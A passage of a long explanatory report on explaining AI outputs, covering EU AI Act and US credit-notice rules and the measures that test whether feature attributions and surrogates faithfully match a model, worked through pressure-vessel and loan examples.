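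These instructions must state how accurate the system is and by which measures. Where applicable, they must also describe its technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The Article does not require them to state how accurate that explanatory information is. A provider could correctly report that its software displays SHAP values and that its predictions are right 92% of the time, without testing whether the values suit the deployer's question. The deployer could reasonably object that such instructions are incomplete, since using the output appropriately requires knowing when the explanations fail, but it would have to argue for that reading.

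Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking account of the interpretation tools available, and to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. A false explanation can prevent them from interpreting the output correctly, but the Article sets no test for the tools.

Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation from the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety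 or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated.

A lender might try to satisfy Article 86 with a sentence such as "Our system scored your application below the pass mark, and a credit officer confirmed the refusal." This describes the system's role but gives little explanation of the low score. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, argued in 2026 that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The lender's sentence would fail that test. A court could also find it inadequate if it read "meaningful" as the Court of Justice did in CK's case.

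Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. If a lender refuses someone by fully automated means, the GDPR applies first. Article 86 adds most where a person makes the decision and uses the system as one source of evidence. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, suggests that overlap with the GDPR may limit the new right's practical effect.

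The starting date of the Article 86 right is also uncertain. The amended Article 113, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it keeps the general date of 2 August 2026, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* also gives. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies them as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. A refused applicant could argue that Annex III already identifies the systems, and a lender could respond that no Annex III system is legally high-risk before December 2027. Until a court decides, a cautious lender would prepare to give explanations.

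Article 86 gives the worker beside the pressure vessel no right to an explanation. It covers only systems listed in Annex III, and it excludes that Annex's entry on critical infrastructure, such as gas supply. Pressure equipment appears in Annex I. If the vessel model counted as high-risk under that heading, the provider would have to meet transparency duties to the operator from August 2028, but it would still not have to give the worker an explanation.

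### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal statute, entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons. Regulation B, the binding rule that implements it, requires lenders to state the principal reasons. A lender cannot just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. It must normally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and the notice must give either the reasons or the applicant's right to ask for them.

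The official commentary on Regulation B, which protects lenders who follow it in good faith, comes close to requiring fidelity because the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. A lender that used a scoring system may name only factors in that system and must include every one that was a principal reason. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

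The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, applied these duties to complex models in two guidance documents. In Circular 2022-03, it took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm that prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders not to choose the closest reason on the regulation's sample form when none of those listed is accurate.

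The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the current status of either circular before citing it. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the statute, the regulation and the commentary, so it does not depend on the circulars.

### One loan refusal under both sets of rules

Suppose a lender uses the same scorecard in Austria and the United States. The scorecard adds points for four factors, and the lender approves anyone with at least 100 points. An applicant scores 75, and the lender's software rejects her application without human involvement.

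| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of people who just pass | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly debt payments | 20 | 45 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Time at present address | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Income | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 75 | 102 | 120 |

In the United States, the lender has to choose the principal reasons, and the commentary describes two acceptable methods. The first picks the factors on which the applicant scores furthest below the people who just passed. This puts her debt payments first, with a shortfall of 25 points, and her credit history second, with 10. The second method compares her with all applicants, which puts her credit history first, with a shortfall of 25, and her debt payments second, with 15. Here the lender could list both. With 20 factors and room to list only four, the choice of comparison group could determine which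 reasons an applicant sees.

This is the starting-point problem again. For a scorecard that only adds points, the second method's shortfalls equal the Shapley values with their signs reversed, if absent features are filled in from all applicants independently.

In Austria, the lender could tell her which four facts it used and what change would have led to approval. If monthly payments of €400 instead of €800 would have earned her 45 points for debt, her total would have been exactly 100, and the lender could truthfully write, "With monthly debt payments of €400, we would have approved your application." The US notice need only list "monthly debt payments" and "length of credit history", so she would not learn from it how large a change she needs.

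Both explanations could still mislead her. Suppose five years at her present address would have earned 35 points for that factor instead of 10. That change alone would also have brought her to 100. Yet both US methods rank her address third, so a lender that gives only two reasons will leave it out. The Austrian letter lists her address among the facts used, but its only counterfactual is about debt. She may never learn that moving house was enough to lose her the loan, and so may never contest the use of that factor.

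A notice does not have to state how a factor counted, so it can also mislead applicants. For example, a model might deduct points for very long employment because long-serving workers are closer to retirement. A notice that gives "length of employment" as the reason would name the right factor and fit the wording of the commentary, but most applicants would assume that they had not worked long enough. They would also miss a sign that the model might be penalising age.

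Unlike the explanations in these examples, one taken from a surrogate model can be false. Suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with a black box that uses time at address and ignores credit history. People who have moved recently also tend to have short credit histories, so a surrogate fitted to the lender's records might produce "length of credit history" as the reason for refusal. This would break the US rule, because the black box never scored that factor, and it would not describe the procedure actually applied, as EU law requires. The letter would look like a correct one, so the applicant could spend years building a credit history before a second refusal gave her any reason to doubt it.

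### Aviation and banking

The AI Act mostly leaves aircraft to aviation law. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products under the sectoral laws in Section B of Annex I, which cover much of aviation, and Articles 13, 14 and 86 are not among them. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* points out that the Omnibus also changed the civil aviation regulation. The detailed expectations therefore come from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

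EASA's explainability objectives are guidance, set out in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The paper separates the needs of developers, certifiers and accident investigators from those of pilots and other users during operation. Investigators can study a recording for weeks, but a pilot may have only seconds to use an explanation. For users, the objectives cover how clear, detailed and timely explanations are. Applicants seeking approval should also ensure that an explanation is valid and show how reliable the output is. This goes further than Article 13 of the AI Act because applicants are expected to validate the explanation itself, though they still have to propose how.

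In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal to turn this work into detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, along with acceptable means of compliance. Acceptable means of compliance are methods EASA accepts in advance for satisfying a rule, though a company may propose another method. Because it is a proposal, the document imposes no duties.

Bank supervisors worry instead that a bank may hold too little capital against losses if it misunderstands its own model. The Financial Stability Institute, which is part of the Bank for International Settlements and advises supervisors, addressed this in *Managing Explanations* (2025), by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues. They report that existing guidelines on model risk rarely mention explainability explicitly, though many of their requirements are hard to meet without it. They also warn that post-hoc methods can be inaccurate and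 unstable.

They propose letting banks trade some explainability for better performance if the banks manage the resulting risk. For models that determine a bank's required capital, a supervisor could restrict complex AI to certain kinds of exposure, or set a minimum requirement that applies whatever the model calculates. A minimum limits the damage even when nobody knows that the explanation is wrong, much like the extra measurements in the FDA's vial example. But the paper is advice to supervisors, and it does not permit banks to do anything their own supervisor has not allowed.

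### What the voluntary standards add

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254, in 2025. It describes different groups' explainability objectives and approaches for meeting those objectives during a system's life. Teams can use it to check that they have not forgotten anyone who needs an explanation, but following it does not establish that a particular explanation is true.

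The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses the truth of explanations more directly. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues propose voluntary principles: a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, its users should be able to understand these explanations, the explanations should correctly reflect how the system produced the outputs, and the system should operate only within the conditions for which it was designed.

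NIST calls the third principle explanation accuracy, which is another name for fidelity. A system can meet the first principle with a false explanation, because that principle requires only that the system give an explanation. It can also meet the second if that explanation is easy to understand. Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. When they wrote, standard measures existed for decision accuracy, but researchers were still developing them for explanation accuracy.

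## Measuring whether an explanation matches the model

Researchers measure fidelity by comparing an explanation with the model's outputs. Many measures exist because people can read the same explanation as several different claims, and each claim needs a different test. For example, "the wall contributed 0.5" could mean that a sound wall would have lowered the vessel's risk by 0.5, that the wall mattered more than any other feature, or that the thin wall was enough on its own to condemn the vessel.

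In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) sort eight measures into three groups. Correspondence measures compare the numbers in an attribution with the output changes they should predict. Dependence measures show how much the output changes when a tester alters the features the explanation names. Measures of retained support show whether those features alone keep the output high. A surrogate model can be checked more directly, because a tester can compare its outputs with the original model's.

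### Surrogate error, R² and agreement on the decision

To test a surrogate $g$, run it and the model $f$ on the same $n$ cases and average the squared differences between their outputs:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(z_i) - g(z_i)\bigr)^2.$$

This error is hard to judge alone, since an error of 0.15 is small if the model's outputs range over thousands and large if they all lie between 0 and 1. Analysts therefore compare it with the variance of the model's outputs:

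$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \bigl(f(z_i) - g(z_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \bigl(f(z_i) - \bar f\bigr)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the model's average output. An $R^2$ of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces every output, and 0 means that it does no better than repeating the average. Statisticians usually compute $R^2$ against real observations. Here the model's outputs take their place, so a surrogate can score highly by copying a model that is wrong about real vessels.

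The vessel's surrogate, $g = -0.05 + 0.5a + 0.3b$, is off by 0.15 in all eight combinations of features, so its mean squared error is 0.0225. The model's outputs have an average of 0.35 and a variance of 0.1075, which gives

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.0225}{0.1075} \approx 0.79.$$

The missing 0.21 comes entirely from the interaction between the wall and vibration, which a sum of separate terms cannot express.

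Agreement on the decision is the share of cases in which the surrogate and the model fall on the same side of the limit. The vessel's surrogate agrees with the model in six of the eight combinations, or three quarters. They disagree on vibrating vessels with a sound wall ($a = 0$, $b = 1$).

This error would mislead an engineer choosing a repair for a vessel with all three features. Mending the wall leaves the combination of features that the surrogate gets wrong. The surrogate predicts a risk of 0.25 after that repair and 0.45 after removing the vibration instead, so the engineer would conclude that no single repair can return the vessel to service, even though mending the wall would be enough.

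A surrogate can have a poor $R^2$ and still agree on every decision. Suppose the analyst fits a linear surrogate only to the vessel in question and the three combinations that differ from it in one feature. The result is

$$g_{\text{near}} = -0.5 + 0.8a + 0.6b,$$

which is exact for those four. Across all eight combinations its $R^2$ is only 0.16, because it gives a sound, still vessel an impossible risk of −0.5. Yet it makes the right decision in every case and predicts the effect of both repairs correctly.

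$R^2$ is therefore the better choice when the size of the output matters, as when the operator ranks vessels by urgency. Agreement is better when the operator only needs to know which side of the limit a vessel falls on. Both scores describe only the cases the tester ran, so the tester should report which cases those were. A useless surrogate can also score high on agreement. If the model keeps 95% of a fleet in service, a surrogate that never withdraws a vessel agrees with it 95% of the time. Here too, the tester should count missed and needless withdrawals separately.

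### Deletion and insertion curves

A feature attribution gives a tester no second model to run, but its ranking can be checked by removing features from the case, starting with the most important, and recording the output after each removal. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly. With $M$ features, the average drop is

$$D = \frac{1}{M+1}\sum_{k=0}^{M}\bigl[f(x) - f(x_{-k})\bigr],$$

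where $x_{-k}$ is the case without its $k$ top-ranked features. An insertion curve runs the other way. The tester starts with every feature absent, restores the most important first, and averages the outputs:

$$I = \frac{1}{M+1}\sum_{k=0}^{M} f(x_{+k}),$$

where $x_{+k}$ contains only the $k$ top-ranked features. High values are good in both formulas. Some software reports the area under the deletion curve instead, and then a low value is good.

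The tester has to decide how to represent an absent feature. Shanklin and colleagues describe image tests in which deletion overwrites patches of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, and insertion restores pixels to a blurred copy of the picture. Such pictures may look unlike anything in the model's training data, which can distort the scores. For the vessel, an absent feature counts as 0. The possible rankings receive the following scores.

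| Ranking, most important first | Deletion: average drop in risk | Insertion: average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wall, vibration, age | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Wall, age, vibration | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Vibration, wall, age | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Vibration, age, wall | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Age, wall, vibration | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Age, vibration, wall | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The Shapley ranking, which puts the wall first and age last, gets the top score on both curves. A ranking that puts age ahead of vibration gets the same score on deletion, because once the tester has replaced the thin wall with a sound one, removing vibration has no more effect than removing age. That ranking scores lower on insertion, because restoring vibration to a thin-walled vessel raises the risk from 0.3 to 0.9, while restoring age does nothing. A tester should therefore draw both curves when features act together.

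Some explanations name a few features without ranking them. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when the tester removes the named features, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when the tester removes everything else, and should be small. An explanation that names only the wall has a comprehensiveness of 0.8, the largest drop possible, but a sufficiency of 0.6, because a thin wall alone produces a risk of only 0.3. Comprehensiveness alone would not show that the explanation is incomplete. Naming vibration as well leaves comprehensiveness at 0.8 and lowers sufficiency to 0.

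None of these scores depends on the sizes of the attributions. Shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0 give the same ranking as shares of 0.8, 0.6 and 0, so both produce the same curves.

### Infidelity

Infidelity does test the sizes. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, the 2019 paper that proposed it, treats an attribution as a prediction of how the output will change. In the notation of Shanklin and colleagues, the measure is

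$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

 

Here $I$ is a change to the case, $\phi^{\top} I$ is the drop in output that the attribution predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop. For the vessel, if we remove some features, the predicted drop is the sum of their shares. A perfect score is 0.

Removing one feature at a time lowers the vessel's risk by 0.8 for the wall, 0.6 for vibration and 0 for age. The Shapley values predict 0.5, 0.3 and 0, so their infidelity over these three changes is

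$$\frac{(0.5-0.8)^2 + (0.3-0.6)^2 + 0^2}{3} = 0.06.$$

The gap again comes from the interaction. A thin wall and a vibrating vessel together add an extra 0.6 to the risk, and fixing either one removes all of it. Adding up the drops from single removals therefore counts the 0.6 twice, giving 1.4 although the risk can only fall by 0.8. Shapley values split the 0.6 equally, which gives the right total but understates how much each repair would lower the risk on its own.

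Which attribution has the lower infidelity depends on the changes the tester includes. The table compares removing one feature at a time with removing each of the eight possible groups of features, including the empty group.

| Shares for wall, vibration, age | Infidelity, one feature at a time | Infidelity, all groups |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values: 0.5, 0.3, 0 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| Single removals: 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
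| Best possible for all groups: 0.575, 0.375, 0.075 | 0.036 | 0.028 |

The attribution in the last row is the least-squares solution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives this as the general way to minimise infidelity for a fixed set of changes. The solution gives age a share of 0.075, although age does not appear in the model's formula, because giving age a little credit happens to reduce the average error that the interaction causes. A team that picked the explanation with the lowest infidelity would therefore tell the engineer that age mattered.

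*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* also shows that many existing explanation methods minimise infidelity, each for its own kind of change. A test that uses one method's kind of change will therefore favour that method, so testers should choose changes that suit the decision being made. If the engineer can make only one repair, single removals are the right test, and the Shapley values do badly on it.

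A related measure uses the correlation between predicted and actual drops instead of the squared error. The Shapley values score 0.99 on this measure for single removals, because correlation does not penalize both nonzero shares for being too small. A correlation this high is enough for deciding which feature to examine first, but not for predicting whether a repair will bring the risk below 0.2.

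### Choosing a measure when they disagree

The measures also disagree outside the vessel example. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four yes/no features and three attributions for the same output, and each attribution came first on a different measure. One perfectly predicted the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity was 0. But its two top-ranked features came last on the other two measures, with a sufficiency of 19, against 13 for the best attribution, and a comprehensiveness of 14, against 19 for the best. These gaps are large relative to the model's score of 20 for the case.

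They conclude that "faithfulness" does not specify what an explanation claims, and that this has to be decided for each setting. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant credit. A short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 points to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice limited to two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the lender's record of credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

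Ranking by single removals would fix this notice but fail in other cases. Suppose a model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so single removals assign zero to both factors, while Shapley values split the penalty between them. Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule that covers both cases, but their argument means that a team should justify its choice of measure by the decision the explanation is for, and settle both the question and the measure before seeing any scores.

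| Measure | Question | When to choose it | Vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ | Does the surrogate reproduce the size of the output? | Ranking cases by risk | 0.79 |
| Agreement | Does the surrogate lead to the same decision? | Acting on a fixed limit | 75% |
| Deletion | Does the output depend on the top-ranked features? | Looking for a false pattern in the model | 0.60, the maximum |
| Insertion | Are the top-ranked features enough to produce the output? | Giving a short list of reasons | 0.55, the maximum |
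| Infidelity | Do the shares predict the effect of stated changes? | Choosing a repair or other change | 0.06 for single removals |

The last three rows score the Shapley values, which are perfect on two measures but misleading on the third, the one that matters for choosing a repair.

### Sandia's tests against known answers

*SAGE Intrusion Detection System* (Smith, Acquesta and colleagues, 2021) tested real explanation methods against known formulas like the vessel's. SAGE stands for sensitivity analysis guided explainability. Sensitivity analysis studies how uncertainty in a model's inputs contributes to uncertainty in its output, and engineers have long used it to check simulations.

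They defined the fidelity of an explanation for feature $j$ as

$$F_j = 1 - |\phi_j - \hat\phi_j|,$$

where $\phi_j$ is the feature's exact Shapley value and $\hat\phi_j$ is the importance that the method under test gives it, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A score of 1 is perfect. The scale is lenient. For the vessel, the scaled Shapley values are 0.625, 0.375 and 0, and an explanation that gave all three features an equal third would still average 0.78. The definition also takes Shapley values as the truth, so it marks down a method that correctly measures something else.

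Smith and colleagues built their data from two formulas:

$$y = 2x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3 + x_4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad y = 2x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3x_4.$$

The second formula contains an interaction. They drew each input from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a wider spread for each successive input, and ran each formula once with independent inputs and once with $x_1$ and $x_2$ perfectly correlated. For each of the four versions, they generated 1,000 samples and trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, as the black box.

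They tested eight sets of importance values:

- LIME, SHAP and SHAP-Dep, a version of SHAP that allows for dependence between features, each aggregated over the training data.
- Two importance scores for the forest. One comes from the splits in its trees, and the other records how much accuracy the forest loses when someone shuffles a feature's values.
- Sobol' indices, which give each feature's share of the variance in the output, computed both from the formula and from samples.
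- Shapley values estimated from samples.

The explanations came closest to the exact values when the inputs were independent and did not interact, though even then LIME, SHAP and SHAP-Dep all underestimated $x_2$. Correlation lowered the fidelity of every method, and the interaction lowered it considerably more. The methods gave too little importance to $x_3$ and $x_4$, which act together, and too much to $x_1$ and $x_2$. LIME did noticeably worse than SHAP. SHAP-Dep, despite its purpose, also did worse than SHAP when the model was non-linear. Smith and colleagues attribute this partly to their use of a version of SHAP designed for trees.

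A linear method does poorly on $x_3x_4$ because both inputs centre on zero. Raising $x_3$ increases the output when $x_4$ is positive and lowers it when $x_4$ is negative. Across all the data these effects cancel, so the best straight line gives both inputs a slope of zero, however strongly their product affects the output. The vessel is an easier case because its interaction only adds risk, so a linear surrogate still captures part of it.

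The report's abstract states that every explanation method they investigated gave explanations "incongruent with the ML model", but in the detailed results the forest's own two importance scores kept high fidelity throughout, even with correlation and interaction combined. Those scores describe the forest as a whole, so they can't explain individual outputs. LIME and SHAP can, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they tested these methods on a global task, though their designers meant them for single cases. Some of the gap between the explanations and the exact values may also reflect what the forest failed to learn, because the exact values come from the formulas, while the methods explained a forest trained on samples.

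Smith and colleagues recommend using current methods only where the risk is very low, and strongly caution against LIME, SHAP and SHAP-Dep when a model has correlated features or interactions. The caution is reasonable for high-consequence decisions, since most complex models have both. But two formulas with four inputs are limited evidence about single-case explanations.

Smith and colleagues also compared explanations with the judgement of five cybersecurity experts on 20 PDF files, some of them malicious. The model being explained was a forest of 500 trees with 135 features. For one malicious file, all five experts pointed to JavaScript code. The tree version of SHAP also ranked JavaScript first, while SHAP-Dep ranked the number of pages first. Overall, the tree version agreed more with the experts, though often only because it highlighted JavaScript. SHAP-Dep frequently named irrelevant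 features. Smith and colleagues suggest that it needs far more samples with this many features, since its developers had tried it on no more than ten features.

This second comparison measures plausibility more than fidelity. The forest may have relied on the number of pages, in which case SHAP-Dep was right to identify it and the experts' reasons were irrelevant.

### Tests of lenders' explanation tools

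Lenders have no formula with known answers against which to check explanations of their black-box models. Blattner, Stark and colleagues devised tests that work without one in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). The study, a collaboration between FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research centre, and Stanford's business school, used real credit records from 2009 to 2017 and covered tools from seven technology companies as well as free software.

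For the part on refusal notices, the researchers took 3,000 applicants whose predicted chance of default was above 10% and treated them as refused. Five companies and four versions of free software each named four features behind every refusal. Two tests followed:

1. In the nearest neighbour test, the researchers found the other applicant most similar to the refused one on the four named features, and checked whether the model would approve that person. If it often did, something other than the four features must have driven the refusals.
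2. In the perturbation test, they improved the four features and recorded how far the predicted chance of default fell. They compared the result with changes to four random features and to four closely correlated ones.

The table gives averages for complex models, some with hundreds of features, and for a logistic regression, a traditional scoring model with few features. With a good tool, few neighbours are approved, and many applicants are approved after the change.

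| How the tool chose four features | Complex: neighbours approved | Complex: approved after change | Logistic: neighbours approved | Logistic: approved after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On complex models, changes based on LIME beat random ones only 56% of the time and on average slightly raised the predicted chance of default. LIME did well on the logistic regression and did better than SHAP in the perturbation test. Blattner and colleagues suggest that this is because LIME relies on a linear approximation, which suits a simpler model.

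How tools ranked features by SHAP value also had a large effect. Tools that ranked them by absolute size, ignoring whether they raised or lowered the risk, had 15% to 24% of neighbours approved on complex models, compared with 3% to 6% for tools that used only the largest positive values. Ranking by absolute size mixes reasons for refusal with points in the applicant's favour. The refused applicant in the earlier scorecard example scored 10 points lower on credit history than people who just passed and 10 points higher on income, so this ranking would treat her good income as an equally strong reason to refuse her. Two of the three LIME tools also ranked by absolute size, which may partly explain their poor results.

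The two tests fail in different cases. If every old vessel in a fleet has thin walls and no other vessel does, the false explanation "old age" would pass the nearest neighbour test perfectly, because the model withdraws every old vessel. It would fail the perturbation test, because changing the age alone leaves the risk at 0.9. But changing features one by one can make a correct explanation look weak when the prediction depends on many related features, as it does in large credit models. Even the best tool's changes led complex models to approve only 15% of refused applicants. Blattner and colleagues conclude that lenders should read the named features together with those correlated with them.

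These results look more favorable to SHAP than Sandia's, but the studies used different standards. Smith and colleagues compared importance values with exact ones, whereas Blattner and colleagues checked whether four named features did better than four others. A method can get the importance values wrong and still pick useful features. Blattner and colleagues also point out that, without known answers, they can only compare tools with one another and with simple benchmarks. They can't confirm that any tool found the four most important features, which a lender needs to know before telling an applicant that these were the principal reasons.

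## Checking the fidelity tests themselves

A fidelity measure can give a high score to an explanation that misdescribes the model, or a low score to a correct one. Most of these measures delete features and record how the output changes, so their scores depend on how the model treats incomplete inputs. Developers rarely train a model on such inputs, so its response may have little to do with how it handles ordinary cases.

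### Inputs unlike the training data

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large this effect can be. A neural network correctly classified 76.68% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Replacing 90% of each image's pixels, chosen at random, with the average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images altered in the same way classified 63.53% correctly. Most of the useful information was still in the images, so the original network must have failed largely because they were so unlike the ones it was trained on. Anyone who looked only at the first drop would have wrongly concluded that the randomly chosen pixels were the important ones.

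Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. The pressure vessel shows how they can distort a score. Suppose again that all the old vessels in the fleet, and no others, have thin walls. Compare the usual model $f$ with

$$f^* = f + 0.5\,c\,(1 - a).$$

The extra term raises the risk only for an old vessel with a sound wall. The fleet contains no such vessel, so the two models agree on every vessel in it, and training could have produced either. But the ranking "wall, vibration, age" has a deletion score of 0.60 for $f$, the highest possible, and 0.35 for $f^*$, tied for the lowest. The highest-scoring ranking for $f^*$ is "vibration, age, wall", with 0.50.

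Whether this is a fault depends on the question. An engineer who repairs the wall of an old vessel creates the combination the fleet lacks, and she needs to know that $f^*$ would rate it at 0.6 and keep it out of service. But it is a fault if an auditor wants to know how the model separates the vessels now in the fleet, because the score mostly reflects vessels that don't exist.

The tester's choice of replacement value also affects the results. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which deletion and insertion tests ranked six attribution methods differently depending on the replacement value. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) report in *F-Fidelity* that a common deletion measure sometimes gave random explanations better scores than explanations that matched known answers.

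### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a repair called ROAR, short for remove and retrain:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
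4. Repeat with larger shares, training five networks each time to average out chance.

The new network has learned that the average colour means nothing, so a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. A better ranking should produce a larger fall.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. The three basic methods (the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation) all did worse than a random ranking. The plain gradient measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Integrated Gradients adds up these responses along a straight path from a blank image to the picture, and Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps from many noisy copies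 of an image, did far better than random.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a basic weakness in ROAR, which is that the retrained network is not the one the explanation describes. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have carried the same information. In the fleet where wall and age always coincide, an explanation that names the wall is correct for $f$. But if a tester removes the wall from the records and retrains, the new model can use age instead and lose no accuracy, so the correct explanation earns no credit under ROAR.

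Retraining can also hide a feature on which the original model relies. Suppose three sensors pick up a signal $z$ and a shared disturbance $\eta$, both random with an average of zero and the same spread:

$$x_1 = \eta + 0.1z, \qquad x_2 = \eta + 0.2z, \qquad x_3 = \eta.$$

The model must predict whether $z$ is positive. If each sensor also has a little independent noise, fitting a linear model by least squares gives approximately $5(x_2 - x_3)$, which equals $z$. The third sensor carries no information about $z$ by itself, but the model needs it to cancel the disturbance. If a tester replaces $x_3$ with its average of zero, the output becomes $z + 5\eta$, which has the right sign only about 56% of the time. Retraining without $x_3$, as ROAR does, gives $10(x_2 - x_1)$, which again equals $z$, and accuracy recovers. Only the deletion test measures fidelity here, because it correctly shows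 that the original model used the third sensor, while ROAR shows that a model can do without it.

Hooker and colleagues validated ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, all of which shared a disturbance but only four of which carried the signal. They deliberately ranked the 12 features without signal as most important and removed features in that order. Accuracy fell quickly if they didn't retrain the model, but held until all 12 were gone if they retrained it, as ROAR requires. They concluded that only ROAR had shown the ranking to be bad. But a least-squares model can reduce its error by using those 12 features to cancel the disturbance, so the fall without retraining probably reflected, at least in part, the model's actual reliance on them.

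Tests based on retraining, such as ROAR, also do not directly assess the explanation of a specific case, as *Unifying VXAI* (2025) points out. They compare methods across a whole data set, so they give little assurance to someone who has to act on one explanation.

### How blurring improves a ROAR score

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR scores can be improved without using any information about the model. They erased half of each image at random in a set of bird photographs and retrained. Accuracy was 70.99% when they erased scattered pixels and 28.15% when they erased a single rectangle. A rectangle can remove a whole bird, whereas a network can often fill in scattered pixels from their neighbours.

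ROAR may therefore favour explanations that highlight solid patches. Song and colleagues tested this by blurring the maps that explanation methods produced. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the average score in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later variant designed to prevent the shape of the erased area from revealing the image's class. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, so part of these methods' success may have come from the shape of their maps.

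*Local Additive Feature Attribution* still counts ROAR among the more defensible criteria because it explicitly controls for the change in the data. This is a fair reason to use ROAR to compare methods in research, but a weak reason to believe a particular explanation of a deployed model. Researchers who use it for comparison should also report how blurry each method's maps are, as Song and colleagues recommend.

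### Newer repairs

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) identifies another reason why good methods can fail ROAR. Suppose fur counts strongly towards "dog" and only weakly towards "cat". In pictures of dogs, fur ranks high, so ROAR removes it. In pictures of cats, fur may get a negative score because it favours "dog", so it stays. Fur then appears only in the cat pictures, and the retrained network can use it to recognise cats. Accuracy stays high, so the explanation fails the test even though it was right.

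Their main repair keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest, so higher accuracy indicates a better explanation. They adjust only the final layer of the original network instead of training a new one, which keeps the test closer to the model that the explanation describes. They report that the test runs about 100 times faster than full retraining when it uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds. Integrated Gradients beat the other two methods on all three small data sets in this test.

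Cai and colleagues count that result in the scheme's favour because theory led them to expect Integrated Gradients to win. This is partly circular, since the test is meant to check such expectations. The scheme contradicted their expectation once, when Integrated Gradients did no better than random on a large network called SwinT. They suggest cancellation as one possible cause. For the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$, the method compares the case $(1, 1)$ with $(0, 0)$ and gives both features a score of zero, even though setting either feature to 0 on its own would change the output from 0 to 1.

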